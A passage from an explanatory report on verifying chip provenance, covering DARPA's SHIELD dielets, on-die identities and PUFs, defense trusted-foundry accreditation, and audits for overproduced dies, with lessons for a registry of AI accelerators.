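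A new supplier would not necessarily be able to read the old marks, because the sequences and primers were Applied DNA Sciences' secrets. Hundreds of thousands of marked chips may remain in stock or in equipment for decades. To trace them, DLA will need to obtain those secrets or keep paying someone who has them. A registry of AI accelerators would face the same problem if only one private company could read its marks. The registry would also need the manufacturer's cooperation from the start, as would the Pentagon's proposal to place a tiny identity chip inside the package.

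## Building an identity into the package or die

In February 2014, while DLA still required DNA ink, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) proposed putting an electronic identity inside the chip's package. DARPA, which funds early-stage military technology, named the program Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense, or SHIELD. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) describes a separate chip, or "dielet", 100 micrometers on each side, that would have its own encryption engine and tamper sensors and cost less than a cent.

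DARPA doubted that records of ownership could keep up with modern supply chains. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman) gives the example of a component for the F-35 fighter that changes hands 15 times before final installation. With a dielet in the package, any holder could check the part without relying on earlier holders' records.

The dielet has no battery. According to *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, a handheld probe powers it by radio, and it replies through two antennas on its surface. The dielet has no electrical connection to the host chip, whose identity it is supposed to prove. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to redesign the host chip, but the dielet can't test it.

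### One check, step by step

The dielet needs an identity before anyone can check it. In the version by SRI International, a research institute, the factory writes a 64-bit ID and a secret 256-bit key into each dielet's permanent memory while the dielets are still on the wafer. A server stores the same ID and key. Once the dielet is in a package, the server also records which part it belongs to. A check then works as follows:

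1. The operator holds the probe over the package. The dielet powers up and transmits its ID, which a phone or tablet passes to the server.
2. The server looks up the key for that ID and sends back a random number, called the challenge.
3. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its key and returns the result, along with its sensor readings.
4. The server encrypts the same challenge with its own copy of the key. The part passes if the two results match and the sensors show no sign of tampering.

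The key never leaves the dielet during the check, and the challenge is new each time, so a counterfeiter cannot reuse an old answer. SRI's system completed the exchange in one to two seconds, including the internet delay.

Jin and van Dijk (2019), in *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, found that DARPA's original example authentication protocol could let some tampering go undetected. They proposed a replacement that needs half as many rounds of communication with the server. The replacement and a secure way of setting up new dielets would together take up only about another 4 percent of the dielet's permitted area.

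A match proves that a device near the probe holds the key that the server has on file for that ID. It proves something about the host chip only if the installer put the dielet in a package with a genuine chip and the server has the right part on record. Even then, it proves nothing about the chip if someone has copied the key at the factory, in transit or from the server, or has moved the dielet to another package or replaced the die next to it without leaving a trace. Jin and van Dijk saw the journey from the dielet factory to the installation site as the main threat during setup.

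DARPA relied on sensors and deliberate fragility for this last condition. Freifeld and Chaparala's *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies* describes a sensor from Draper, an engineering laboratory. The sensor is a small cell that holds an electric charge and loses some of it when exposed to heat or X-rays, even if the cell has no power. In tests, its voltage fell with each spell of about 90 seconds above 200°C, which is typical of soldering. An X-ray dose of 700 rads had about the same effect as one such spell, and a detailed X-ray scan typically delivers about 20,000 rads.

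These readings need interpretation. A factory also heats a new chip when soldering it to a board, so the server needs a record of the expected number of heatings. A heat sensor would miss a used chip that someone had pulled out of a socket. A laboratory that scans a genuine chip could set off the X-ray sensor, so the laboratory would have to report the scan.

To make the dielet break when someone removes it, Draper etched patterns into its back, leaving the silicon only 3 micrometers thick in places. The dielet still had to survive installation and normal use. Draper made and tested many patterns, and some strengthened the die instead.

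DARPA said that SHIELD would give "100 percent assurance" against threats including recycled, overproduced and cloned parts. Assurance against overproduced parts would require someone other than the foundry to control the supply of dielets. Every genuine chip of that type would also need a dielet. Otherwise a missing dielet, like missing DNA ink, would not prove that a chip was counterfeit.

### What Northrop Grumman and SRI built

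In January 2015, DARPA awarded $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI and $4.1 million to Draper, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015). That September, researchers were still using dummy dielets to practice cutting, sorting and placing such small objects. The real dielets were meant to have up to 100,000 transistors and run on less than 50 microwatts, according to DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015).

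*Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small "Dielets"* (Chorosinski, Sundaram and colleagues, 2017) describes Northrop's design, a dielet 20 micrometers thick made with a 14-nanometer process, which was fairly advanced at the time. One wafer could yield 3.5 million dielets, according to RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016). At the target price of one cent each, they would bring in $35,000, probably several times what a foundry would charge for the wafer. The target was therefore plausible for the silicon, but it left out the cost of installing the dielets and running the readers and server.

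Northrop planned to deliver 1,000 working dielets by January 2018, and to install some in products and test the system with planted counterfeits by January 2019. This trial could have measured how many counterfeits the method catches, a figure DLA never published for DNA ink. Neither Northrop nor DARPA appears to have released a result.

SRI published more about a working system. Its dielet was 30 micrometers thick and was made with an older 28-nanometer process. SRI placed one in the package of a Xilinx programmable chip and authenticated it with a reader connected to an Android device. Its presentation gives how long a check took, but not how many dielets SRI tested or how often a check failed.

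Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* says DARPA was testing two prototype dielets in January 2019. Later that year Serge Leef, who ran the program, said it had reached level 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that a prototype had worked in a realistic setting. AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* reports that Leef put the dielet's cost at under a cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. DARPA was still looking for organizations to adopt it, such as a large defense contractor, the team planning a new weapons platform, or chip companies that might license the technology.

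### Why SHIELD apparently found no regular users

There is no public evidence that any of them put the dielet into regular use. DARPA's program page lists SHIELD as complete and names no user. DLA's April 2026 request for a new marking technology suggests that the chips it buys do not contain dielets.

DARPA has not explained why, but SRI's supply plan suggests a likely reason. A chipmaker would ship its chips to a SHIELD facility, which would install the dielets and return the chips or forward them to a distributor. For an inexpensive chip, the extra shipping and handling could cost far more than the dielet. Installation could also require a custom package with a recess. Manufacturers had already refused to change their approved production processes for DNA ink, and adding dielets was a bigger change.

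The manufacturer would also bear much of the cost, while the benefit would go mostly to buyers worried about counterfeits. DARPA wanted industry to own the central server, but somebody would have to maintain it as long as the chips stayed in use. The program did little for chips already out of production. DARPA's plan allowed users to attach dielets to existing parts they trusted, but they would first have to establish that those parts were genuine.

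DARPA's next program, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), tried to make security part of the chip's design. Leef said that a modern chip took six to nine months to design, and twice as long if it had to be secure (DARPA, 2019). Smaller companies couldn't afford the extra work. According to DARPA's *AISS*, new design software would automatically produce chips with a dedicated security section and help designers weigh protection against cost.

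DARPA (2020) chose two teams, one led by the design-software company Synopsys and the other by Northrop. Northrop and IBM would build on SHIELD technology to create an "Asset Management Infrastructure", a shared ledger of keys, certificates and tracking data for each chip. AISS therefore continued SHIELD's work on record-keeping, but apparently not the separate dielet. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Fraunhofer USA were assigned to attack both the security section and the ledger. DARPA's program page lists no results.

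### A number, a key or a fingerprint

Bernstein and colleagues had already suggested building the dielet's circuit into unused space on the host die. An identity on the die can't be moved to a different die, which removes one of SHIELD's main weaknesses. There are three common kinds of on-die identity.

The simplest built-in identity is a serial number. During testing, the factory permanently sets a row of tiny fuses on the die to encode the number, then records it in a database. This costs very little because the die is already connected to test equipment. A healthy chip should also return the same number every time. But anyone who can read the number can program another device to return it, as counterfeiters already do with the identification codes in cloned memory chips. Someone checking the registry would see that the same number had appeared in two places, but not which chip was the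 original.

A stored key solves this problem because the chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it, as the dielet does. The factory writes the key into fuses or other permanent memory and enrolls the chip with a server. Like a serial number, the key should read the same every time. The chip also needs a circuit to compute the proof. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) gives an area of about 7,000 square micrometers for an encryption circuit in a 14-nanometer design, which is smaller than a dielet. The circuit would take up less than a thousandth of 1 percent of a large AI accelerator die of 800 square millimeters.

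The main weakness of a stored key is that someone may copy it. A dishonest factory employee could copy it during enrollment, or an attacker might later work it out from the chip's power use or radio emissions. The Maryland team planned to try this second attack on AISS. If the server holds copies of all the keys, a single break-in could expose every chip. A public-private key pair avoids this risk because the chip keeps the private key and the server needs only the public one. Current AI accelerators with device certificates already use this approach.

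A physically unclonable function (PUF) gives the chip a fingerprint based on small, accidental manufacturing differences. One common type uses SRAM, a kind of memory whose cells each settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on slight differences between the cell's transistors. Most cells settle the same way each time, but the pattern varies from chip to chip. To enroll a chip, the factory reads the pattern, usually several times, and selects the stable bits. It then records either the pattern or the data needed to correct later readings.

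The readings always contain some errors. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) reports on two types of microcontroller, with 14 boards of each type and 50 readings per board at each temperature. Errors increased with heat for both types, but at 50°C one type had almost twice as many errors as the other. A factory therefore has to measure the error rate for each chip design.

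Selecting stable bits reduces errors. In *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), 1 percent of the selected bits were wrong at room temperature, 1.33 percent at 40 to 80°C, and 1.67 percent after five hours of operation. These rates are low enough to identify a chip. Two different chips disagree on about half their bits, so in a 256-bit fingerprint the right chip would typically have three or four mismatched bits and the wrong one about 128.

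A key is less forgiving, because even one wrong bit makes it useless. If each bit has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of getting all 256 bits right is

(1 − p)²⁵⁶

An error-correcting code makes it more likely that the key can be recovered. The last column of this table gives the chance of recovering a 256-bit key from 64 blocks of seven bits, using a simple code that corrects one error in each block.

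| Condition | Wrong bits | All 256 bits correct | Key recovered with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 1% | 8% | 88% |
| 40 to 80°C | 1.33% | 3% | 80% |
| After five hours of use | 1.67% | 1% | 70% |

A chip whose key fails three times in ten would be useless in a registry, so designers would need repeated readings, a stronger error-correcting code or both, which take more memory cells and circuitry. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a PUF that needs its own control module to collect the fingerprint and correct it 16 bits at a time. Five hours of use is also weak evidence of how a PUF would perform in an AI accelerator, which may run hot for years.

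An arbiter PUF sends two signals along matching paths and records which arrives first. Changing the challenge changes the paths, so one chip can answer a huge number of challenges. But Tashdid and colleagues note that an attacker who collects enough answers can train a model to predict the rest. An SRAM fingerprint can't provide new answers in this way, so the chip has to keep it secret or use it only to make a key.

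None of these identities reveals a chip's earlier use. A recycled chip still has its original number, key and fingerprint, so the buyer has to learn its history from the registry.

### Several dies in one package

Many large processors, including AI accelerators, now combine several small dies, called chiplets, in one package. An interposer, a layer of silicon with fine wiring, can connect them. An identity on one chiplet does not identify the others, and a registry's operators would want to know if someone had moved that chiplet to a different package.

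In *SAFE-SiP*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) propose checking every chiplet each time the processor starts. Each chiplet scrambles its secret signature before sending it, which keeps competing vendors from learning one another's signatures. A trusted chiplet compares the result with the expected value and shuts off any chiplet that doesn't match. The scheme added an average of 3.05 percent to the chip area in five test designs. The check verifies where a chiplet came from, but it can't detect whether the vendor built something harmful into it.

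This arrangement fails if someone compromises the trusted chiplet. In *AuthenTree* (2025), Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman divide the work among several chiplets that first check one another. If a chiplet fails the check, others repeat it over different wires to find out whether the chiplet or the wiring is at fault. The check took less than a microsecond, and the added circuitry took up as little as 0.48 percent of the area. But the method assumes each chiplet already has a PUF or another signature that is hard to copy.

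*InterPUF* ties the chiplets to a particular package. Signals race along pairs of routes in the interposer, and the system combines the stable results into a fingerprint of the wiring. During enrollment, each chiplet mixes this fingerprint with its own secret identity to produce a value that the interposer stores. A chiplet moved to another package can no longer reproduce its value, because the wiring there is different. A full check takes about 5 to 30 microseconds per chiplet, and the wiring and PUF add at most 0.23 percent to the area of the test designs.

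The evidence for *InterPUF* comes from simulations of only five chips. Repeated readings agreed on 98.2 percent of bits, but a single wrong bit changes the combined fingerprint completely, so the design has to discard unstable bits and take majority votes. A simulated attempt to predict the PUF's answers did no better than guessing, but it used a simple statistical method and 8,000 examples, so a stronger attack might do better. The design also requires an interposer with adjustable wiring, and most current interposers have fixed wiring.

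In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) tested a different method on a real programmable chip made of several dies. One die switches small circuits on and off at chosen frequencies and measures how the voltage of the shared power supply responds. Changes to a neighboring die or the interposer alter this response, even if the measuring die has no data connection to them. The method detected added malicious circuits and tampering with the interposer. However, it needs a reference measurement from before any tampering. It was also designed for programmable chips, so the maker of an AI accelerator would have to build in the sensors.

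All of these methods depend on someone enrolling the right parts. In *InterPUF*, the company that packages and tests the chip enrolls them, using a secure device that signs a record of each chip's identity, wafer and lot. If that company enrolls a counterfeit chiplet whose signature looks valid, the chiplet will pass every later check.

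## Certifying the factories

An embedded identity can't expose a packaging company that enrolls the wrong die, so a buyer also needs reason to trust the companies that make the chip. For custom chips, the Defense Department relies on the Trusted Foundry Program, under which the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies at each stage of production. The program is mainly meant to stop someone in the supply chain from copying a secret design or adding a hidden function to it, the kind of threat against which laboratory tests are least effective.

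### From one IBM contract to 83 suppliers

The government first tried owning a factory. Around 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA) set up a wafer plant at Fort Meade, Maryland, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. Such a plant needs new equipment every few years to stay current, and the agency gave up as the cost rose.

In 2004 the department and the NSA turned to IBM, the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips they needed. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony for GAO, describes how a new NSA office managed the contract and gave the whole government access to IBM's plants. In 2006 the program began accepting companies with older technology. By August 2014 it had 64 suppliers, but IBM was the only one with leading-edge processes that met the department's needs. Industry officials told GAO that contractors made little use of the other suppliers.

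The list kept growing and reached 83 entries by September 2024, according to Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*. Some entries may be separate sites of the same company, since General Dynamics appeared twice on the 2016 list.

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing the people and processes behind a chip. A trusted source must keep an unbroken chain of custody, guard against interruptions in supply, prevent tampering, and protect the chip from anyone trying to work out its design. To gain accreditation, a company needs security clearances for its site and staff. According to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a defense industry presentation, DMEA also looks for:

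- a chain-of-custody plan, with procedures and records to support it
- a system for controlling quality and tracking changes to the design
- controls on the production process
- internal and external audits

Each accreditation covers particular kinds of work. For example, the Trusted Foundry Program's 2016 list shows that DPA Components International was accredited to package and test chips but not to make wafers. DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for BAE Systems, lists the fields it covers and gives a renewal date two years later. DMEA must also review accreditations every year.

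### One order through the chain

Suppose a contractor needs a custom encryption chip for a military radio. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires an accredited supplier for custom chips in important systems. If none is available, the head of the military service or agency must approve another source. Here, accredited companies can do all the work:

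1. An accredited design house draws the circuit. It will probably license some ready-made blocks from other companies, so the first handover happens before the design is finished.
2. The design house sends the layout to a mask maker. The two companies must confirm that the file has not changed on the way, and the mask maker must keep it secret because it contains the whole circuit.
3. The mask maker sends the masks to the foundry. An accredited foundry may also make ordinary commercial chips, so the contractor has to order the trusted process. The foundry must control who handles the masks and wafers, and account for any wafers it scraps.
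4. The foundry ships the wafers to a packaging company. The two must agree on how many good dies there are, or someone could remove or replace a few without anyone noticing.
5. The packaging company sends the finished chips to a test house, which must account for the chips that fail as well as those that pass. Otherwise the failures could reach the open market.
6. An accredited broker may hold the chips before delivering them to the contractor.

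If the packaging company has no accreditation, the foundry's certificate does not cover what happens to the dies after they leave the foundry. Accrediting the test house would not close this gap, because the dies could be swapped before they reach the testers. The contractor also has to protect the chip after delivery, when its staff load the encryption keys and solder the chip to a board. DMEA's list of accredited fields includes neither step.

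The licensed blocks can be a problem even when every company is honest. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) describes a project to build a chip for military GPS receivers. The contract required the companies to hand over all their design information, but licensing restrictions kept out some critical blocks, which limited the government's ability to rebuild the design and check it independently.

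DFARS's *246.870-2 Policy* (2026) still applies its order of sources to purchases from accredited suppliers. This makes sense because some of those suppliers are brokers, who may handle chips carefully without being authorized by the company that made them.

The program also leaves out most of the chips the military uses, because these are ordinary commercial products. It matters more for major weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense said in its 2018 budget request that about 30 percent of its major programs relied on the Trusted Foundry.

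### How certified capacity fell behind

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, warned that the Defense Department dealt with chip supply problems only as they arose. The department nevertheless continued to rely on IBM alone for leading-edge chips. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the US. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business. The transfer closed in July 2015, and GAO found no near-term alternative to the factories.

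The department kept its access to the factories, but they no longer made the most advanced chips. Chipmakers label each generation of technology in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the government's one trusted source of advanced chips was still limited to 32 nanometers and above in July 2017. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process on March 31, 2023, when the leading foundries were already making 3-nanometer chips. Coleman's review found no plan, as of August 2023, to accredit anything more advanced.

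The GPS project, for example, needed a chip made with a process that no accredited factory offered. The department refused to waive the accreditation rule, so the project team spent more than two years working out other protections and getting them approved. One was to leave the military features out of the design that went to the factory and add them after production.

As a small buyer, the military could do little to close the gap. Mak told Congress that a leading-edge plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run. Only companies that sell chips in enormous numbers can recover that money. The military wants small quantities of unusual chips, for decades after commercial customers have switched to newer ones.

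If a weapons program needs 10,000 chips and each wafer yields 200 good ones, the program would order 50 wafers, or about two hours' output for a foundry that processes 20,000 a month. The foundry has little reason to get security clearances for its staff, change its procedures and admit government assessors for such a small order.

The department could pay for the extra security, but the cost would be spread over few chips. Estimates for adding protections for classified work to a commercial process ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, figures that Coleman's panel did not consider credible without further analysis. Even the lowest estimate would add $2,000 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. The Trusted Foundry contract helps by pooling orders from many programs, but the total is still small compared with demand for phone or data center chips.

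Accrediting more companies did not solve the problem either, because most of them had older technology. A long list of suppliers can make a packaging company easier to replace, but it doesn't help a program that needs a chip only two or three factories in the world can make.

### Trusting the site or measuring the product

By 2019 some officials thought the U.S. Department of Defense should stop trying to secure whole factories. The department's paper *The U.S. Defense Department’s New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (2019) called the trusted-foundry model outdated, although it accepted that foundries with older processes still met an important need. It proposed borrowing "zero trust" from network security, where engineers assume an intruder is already inside and design protections accordingly.

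For chips, this became "quantifiable assurance". A foundry already records a great deal about each wafer for quality control, and the government would use the same records to look for tampering. An unexplained delay, for example, might mean someone had taken a batch aside to alter it. Other records could show that the foundry had treated a military batch differently or made more chips than the customer ordered.

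Supporters argued that this would open up the best commercial factories, and that clearances could not prove a chip was safe. A cleared employee can still tamper with a wafer. According to Coleman's panel, the trusted model rests on the unverified assumption that good commercial practice protects a chip from alteration.

The panel also thought that the program concentrated on the wrong stage of production. It rated the risks as follows:

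| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk of exposing secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the program |
| Making masks | Medium to low | Low |
| Making wafers | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing finished chips | High | Medium to high |
| Loading settings and software | High | Depends on the program |

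These ratings are based on expert judgment about advanced chips, not on counts of attacks. The panel's 27 members included employees of Intel and Qualcomm, and chip companies would benefit if the government asked for less security in their factories. But the panel also included members from the NSA and Sandia National Laboratories, and its reasoning is plausible. Modern factories are highly automated and measure their wafers constantly, so altering a chip there without leaving a trace would be extremely difficult.

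The case for accrediting sites is strongest when a design is secret. Production data can show that nobody changed a chip, but not that nobody photographed the layout. The rules for classified work also specify who may see it, and no measurement can satisfy that requirement. Accreditation also makes sense for older factories, because many have too little automation to produce useful data.

Quantifiable assurance had practical problems as well. The department tested it in a program called RAMP, in which BAE and Raytheon designed three chips and had them made at Intel and GlobalFoundries. The factories were already collecting nearly all the data the government wanted, and the trial exposed some previously undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data. But the companies reported their data in different formats, and much of the work was manual. Some suppliers would not let the government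 see their software's output without a confidentiality agreement. The trial also left out packaging, one of the stages the panel considered riskiest.

Another weakness is that the foundry supplies the data. Dishonest managers can falsify the records along with the chips, so someone independent has to check the instruments or test a sample of the product. Coleman's panel recommended independent assessors for all the approaches it considered, and noted that the Trusted Foundry Program already used them. The panel also objected to the name, because assurance is a judgment based on evidence that nobody can quantify.

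The department had told its inspector general that it couldn't plan a move to quantifiable assurance until someone had proved that the method protected chips at least as well as trusted foundries did. In 2022 the Senate Armed Services Committee feared that this requirement was an "insurmountable hurdle", since it is hard to prove that any security model works, and asked for the review that Coleman led. The panel concluded that the department needed both measurement to detect alteration and accredited sites to protect secrets.

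### Policy and funding in 2026

Current policy largely follows this advice. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), in effect since June 27, 2025, directs military services and agencies to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". It also recognizes "evidence-based assurance", which means judging a chip by test results, security features and other evidence, and any other risk-based method that the head of the service or agency has approved. Accreditation is therefore still the rule for custom chips, but a program that needs a more advanced manufacturing process can use one of these alternatives.

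The government is still working out what evidence to require. On August 25, 2026, the NSA and the department's hardware laboratories published a catalog of threats to custom chips and a guide to the lowest of three planned levels of assurance. Rambus, a chip technology company, says the guide helps in cases that accredited suppliers can't cover and does not replace the existing requirements.

DMEA is also trying to gain access to more factories. It is seeking several companies that already run production plants in the United States (Jamison, 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*). The contracts could be worth up to $500 million in total, but the department has not committed to spending that amount. In July 2026, Intel completed a defense-backed prototype program using 18A, one of its most advanced processes (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel Foundry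 completes US microelectronics prototype program*). Making prototypes does not give a factory accreditation, but it could give the department a domestic source of leading-edge chips.

The Commerce Department provides much larger subsidies for domestic chip production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) counts 49 subsidized projects at 24 companies. These projects may give the military more factories to choose from, but a factory's location does not show whether anyone has tampered with its chips.

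The Trusted Foundry Program's cost and results are harder to determine. The department does not appear to have published its total spending on the program since 2004, or a count of the tampering that accreditation has prevented or missed. Coleman's panel could not establish how much the department was spending on quantifiable assurance.

### Certifying the makers of AI accelerators

A regulator of AI accelerators would have more leverage over factories than the Defense Department had. The department needed a leading-edge factory to accept special conditions for a small order, whereas the regulator would certify the factories that already make the accelerators. There are only a few of these, and most belong to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. If a law or agreement allowed only certified factories to make governed accelerators, a foundry that refused certification would lose all its orders for them.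 The regulator would still need the cooperation of the factories' host governments, since a US purchasing rule gives inspectors no right to enter a plant in Taiwan.

The cost would also be easier to bear. If certification cost $200 million and covered a million accelerators, it would add $200 to each one, a small amount for a chip that can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. At $5 billion, it would add $5,000. Both totals come from the disputed estimates for classified work, and a registry might need much less secrecy.

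Several features of accreditation would also work well for AI accelerators. The regulator could certify each site for particular kinds of work, require a custody record at every handover, send independent assessors, and make certificates expire. Coleman's panel also recommended giving each chip a permanent identity and recording it in a secure database as early as possible. For accelerators, this would ideally happen before the dies leave the foundry, so that a packaging company could not lose or divert dies that had never been recorded.

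However, the regulator should not copy the separate trusted process. A defense customer can order that process for its own chips and ignore the rest of the factory's output, but a registry has to cover every governed accelerator. Otherwise, anyone who wanted an unregistered one would order it from the uncertified line. The foundry would therefore have to apply the same controls to all its customers' accelerators, including the dies it scraps.

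Certification could also fall behind again if each new process needed its own lengthy approval. GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometer process met the export-control rules in 2020 but did not receive accreditation until March 2023. AI companies would not wait three years for a new chip, and governments would face pressure to grant exceptions. A certificate for the site's counting, custody and enrollment procedures could stay valid when the foundry changes its process, as long as assessors check that the procedures still work.

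Finally, the regulator would have to certify more than the foundry. In June 2026, TSMC and the packaging company Amkor announced a ten-year agreement on advanced packaging in Arizona, I-Connect007 reported. When dies pass from one company to the other, both would need to record the same identities and quantities. Other companies then mount the packages on circuit boards, some of which are made in China, according to *Hidden beneath AI chips, Chinese-made circuit boards raise national security concerns* (Read, 2026). The foundry's certificate does not cover the board or server an accelerator goes into, and the regulator would need to know both to find the accelerator later.

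## Counting what a factory makes

A certified factory could still lie about how many chips it made. The surplus chips would be overproduced parts. Overproduced and cloned parts are the counterfeits most like an unregistered AI accelerator. Inspection is poor at exposing either type, because the silicon can be sound even when a chip was left out of the reported count or cloned without permission.

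Nobody appears to have published separate counts of overproduced and cloned chips. Battelle's *Are Counterfeit Circuits in your Electronic Devices?* and Guin and colleagues both put recycled and remarked chips at about 80 percent of counterfeits. The other five types, including overproduced and cloned chips, together make up the remaining fifth or so.

A regulator would have to look for surplus accelerators by comparing the number on the market with the number made, much as the connector maker Omnetics did.

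### A false yield figure

As an invented example, suppose a factory makes accelerators with very large dies, 63 to a wafer, and also cuts and packages the dies. If 75 percent of the dies work but the factory tells its customer that only 70 percent do, it can hide 31,500 working dies over 10,000 wafers.

| | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 70% | 75% |
| Good dies per wafer | 44.1 | 47.25 |
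| Good dies in total | 441,000 | 472,500 |
| Failed dies in total | 189,000 | 157,500 |

The factory can keep about three good dies from each wafer, or 31,500 altogether. It would have to secretly make 667 extra wafers to get as many.

The customer may not notice. Yield changes as a factory gains experience with a process, and factories treat it as a trade secret, so an outsider has little basis for disputing a reported yield of 70 percent. Chipmakers also have some choice in which dies count as good. They can switch off the broken parts of a large die and sell the rest as a slower product, so even some "failed" dies may be worth stealing.

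An independent retest would settle the question. If an auditor chose 100 wafers at random and tested all 6,300 dies, the standard error of the measured yield would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 6,300) ≈ 0.0055

This is about half a percentage point, so a five-point lie would stand out. The formula assumes that dies fail independently, but real defects tend to cluster on particular wafers. Even if yield had a standard deviation of 10 points from wafer to wafer, though, the average of 100 wafers would have a standard error of only about one point. The auditor would have to choose the wafers before the factory tested them, to keep the factory from preparing a bad batch.

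The auditor could also ask to see the scrap. The factory has reported 189,000 failed dies but has only 157,500, so it would have to hand over the good dies it kept, find 31,500 pieces of fake scrap, or explain the shortfall.

This check cannot detect secret wafers, which appear in neither the yield figure nor the scrap. To find those, the auditor needs the factory's machine records, which show how many wafers were processed with a given set of masks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a stricter control for a security processor that would enforce an international agreement on each AI chip. Each of the factory's machines would need authorization from the agreement's inspectors to make anything other than the approved processor. This might work in a factory with one product, but it would be much harder in a commercial foundry that makes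 many customers' chips on the same machines.

### Packaging slots and memory

A bare die becomes an accelerator only after a packaging company mounts it beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Suppose each accelerator needs one large die, one slot on the packaging line and eight HBM stacks.

The 31,500 hidden dies would then take up more than three weeks on a line that finishes 40,000 accelerators a month. They would also need 252,000 stacks of memory. If the packaging company bought these openly, it would be buying about 7 percent more memory than its reported accelerators needed. The memory makers are separate companies with their own sales records, so the factory would have to deceive them or bring them into the scheme.

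A dishonest packaging company could explain the extra memory by claiming it ruined some packages during assembly. If it received all 472,500 good dies, it would have to claim to have ruined 6.7 percent of them. An auditor should therefore ask to see ruined packages as well as failed dies.

These counts work less well if the dies are shipped to another country, where someone with a stock of old memory can package them. The shortage of memory then limits how many accelerators that person can build, but those accelerators cannot be detected from current sales records.

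### An entry for every die

Bulk counts can reveal that dies are missing, but not which ones. *Hardware Metering* (Tehranipoor, 2018) describes ways for a designer to track individual chips after handing the design to a factory. Passive metering gives each chip an identity, and active metering also lets the designer decide whether the chip will work.

In passive metering, the factory reads each die's identity when it first tests the wafer and records whether the die passed. The identity can include the die's coordinates on the wafer, so the database can hold an entry for each of the 630,000 positions in the example, including the failures. If a die recorded as scrap later turns up in a working server, the regulator knows which wafer it came from and who reported it as a failure.

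A factory could get around this by giving a surplus die the serial number of a legitimate one. Tehranipoor notes that anyone checking a few chips out of millions would be unlikely to come across both. Suppose the factory duplicates 31,500 numbers and an inspector reads 1,000 chips at random from the 472,500 in use. The expected number of matching pairs is

31,500 × (1,000 / 472,500)² ≈ 0.14

which gives the inspector about a 13 percent chance of finding one. With 5,000 chips the chance rises to about 97 percent. A rule that every chip must regularly report its number would expose the duplicates much faster, but only among the chips whose holders comply.

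A fingerprint based on manufacturing differences is much harder to duplicate. But the factory can still make surplus chips, and the designer will find out only by obtaining one and finding that its fingerprint is not in the database.

A dishonest test facility can also compromise enrollment. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* considers a facility that reads a chip's identity during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. In the proposed defense, the chip builds its identity from the fingerprints of several of its circuit blocks, then encrypts it with a key from a secure device at the facility before sending it to the ledger. This protects the identity in transit unless someone has compromised the device, but it does not force the facility to enroll every die it tests.

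### Dies that need a key

A lock makes an unenrolled die much less valuable, because the die will not work properly without a key. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) explains the usual method, called logic locking. The designer adds gates at chosen points in the circuit, each controlled by one bit of the key. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. With the wrong key, the chip flips signals it should leave alone and gives wrong results.

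EPIC, a well-known early version, dates from 2008. When a die first powers up, it generates a public and a private key and burns them into fuses. The factory sends the public key to the designer, who encrypts the unlocking key so that only that die can use it. A cloned die would generate its own keys, so its maker would also have to ask the designer to unlock it.

EPIC does not stop overproduction, because the factory has to unlock a die before testing it. In the yield example, the factory could request keys for all 630,000 dies, report that 441,000 had passed, and keep 31,500 that were both working and unlocked. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, identify this as the flaw in most earlier locks, since a factory can understate its yield and ask for more keys. Tehranipoor finds the same flaw in several other designs, including locks that start a chip in a useless state and release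 it only after the right sequence of inputs.

### The secure split test

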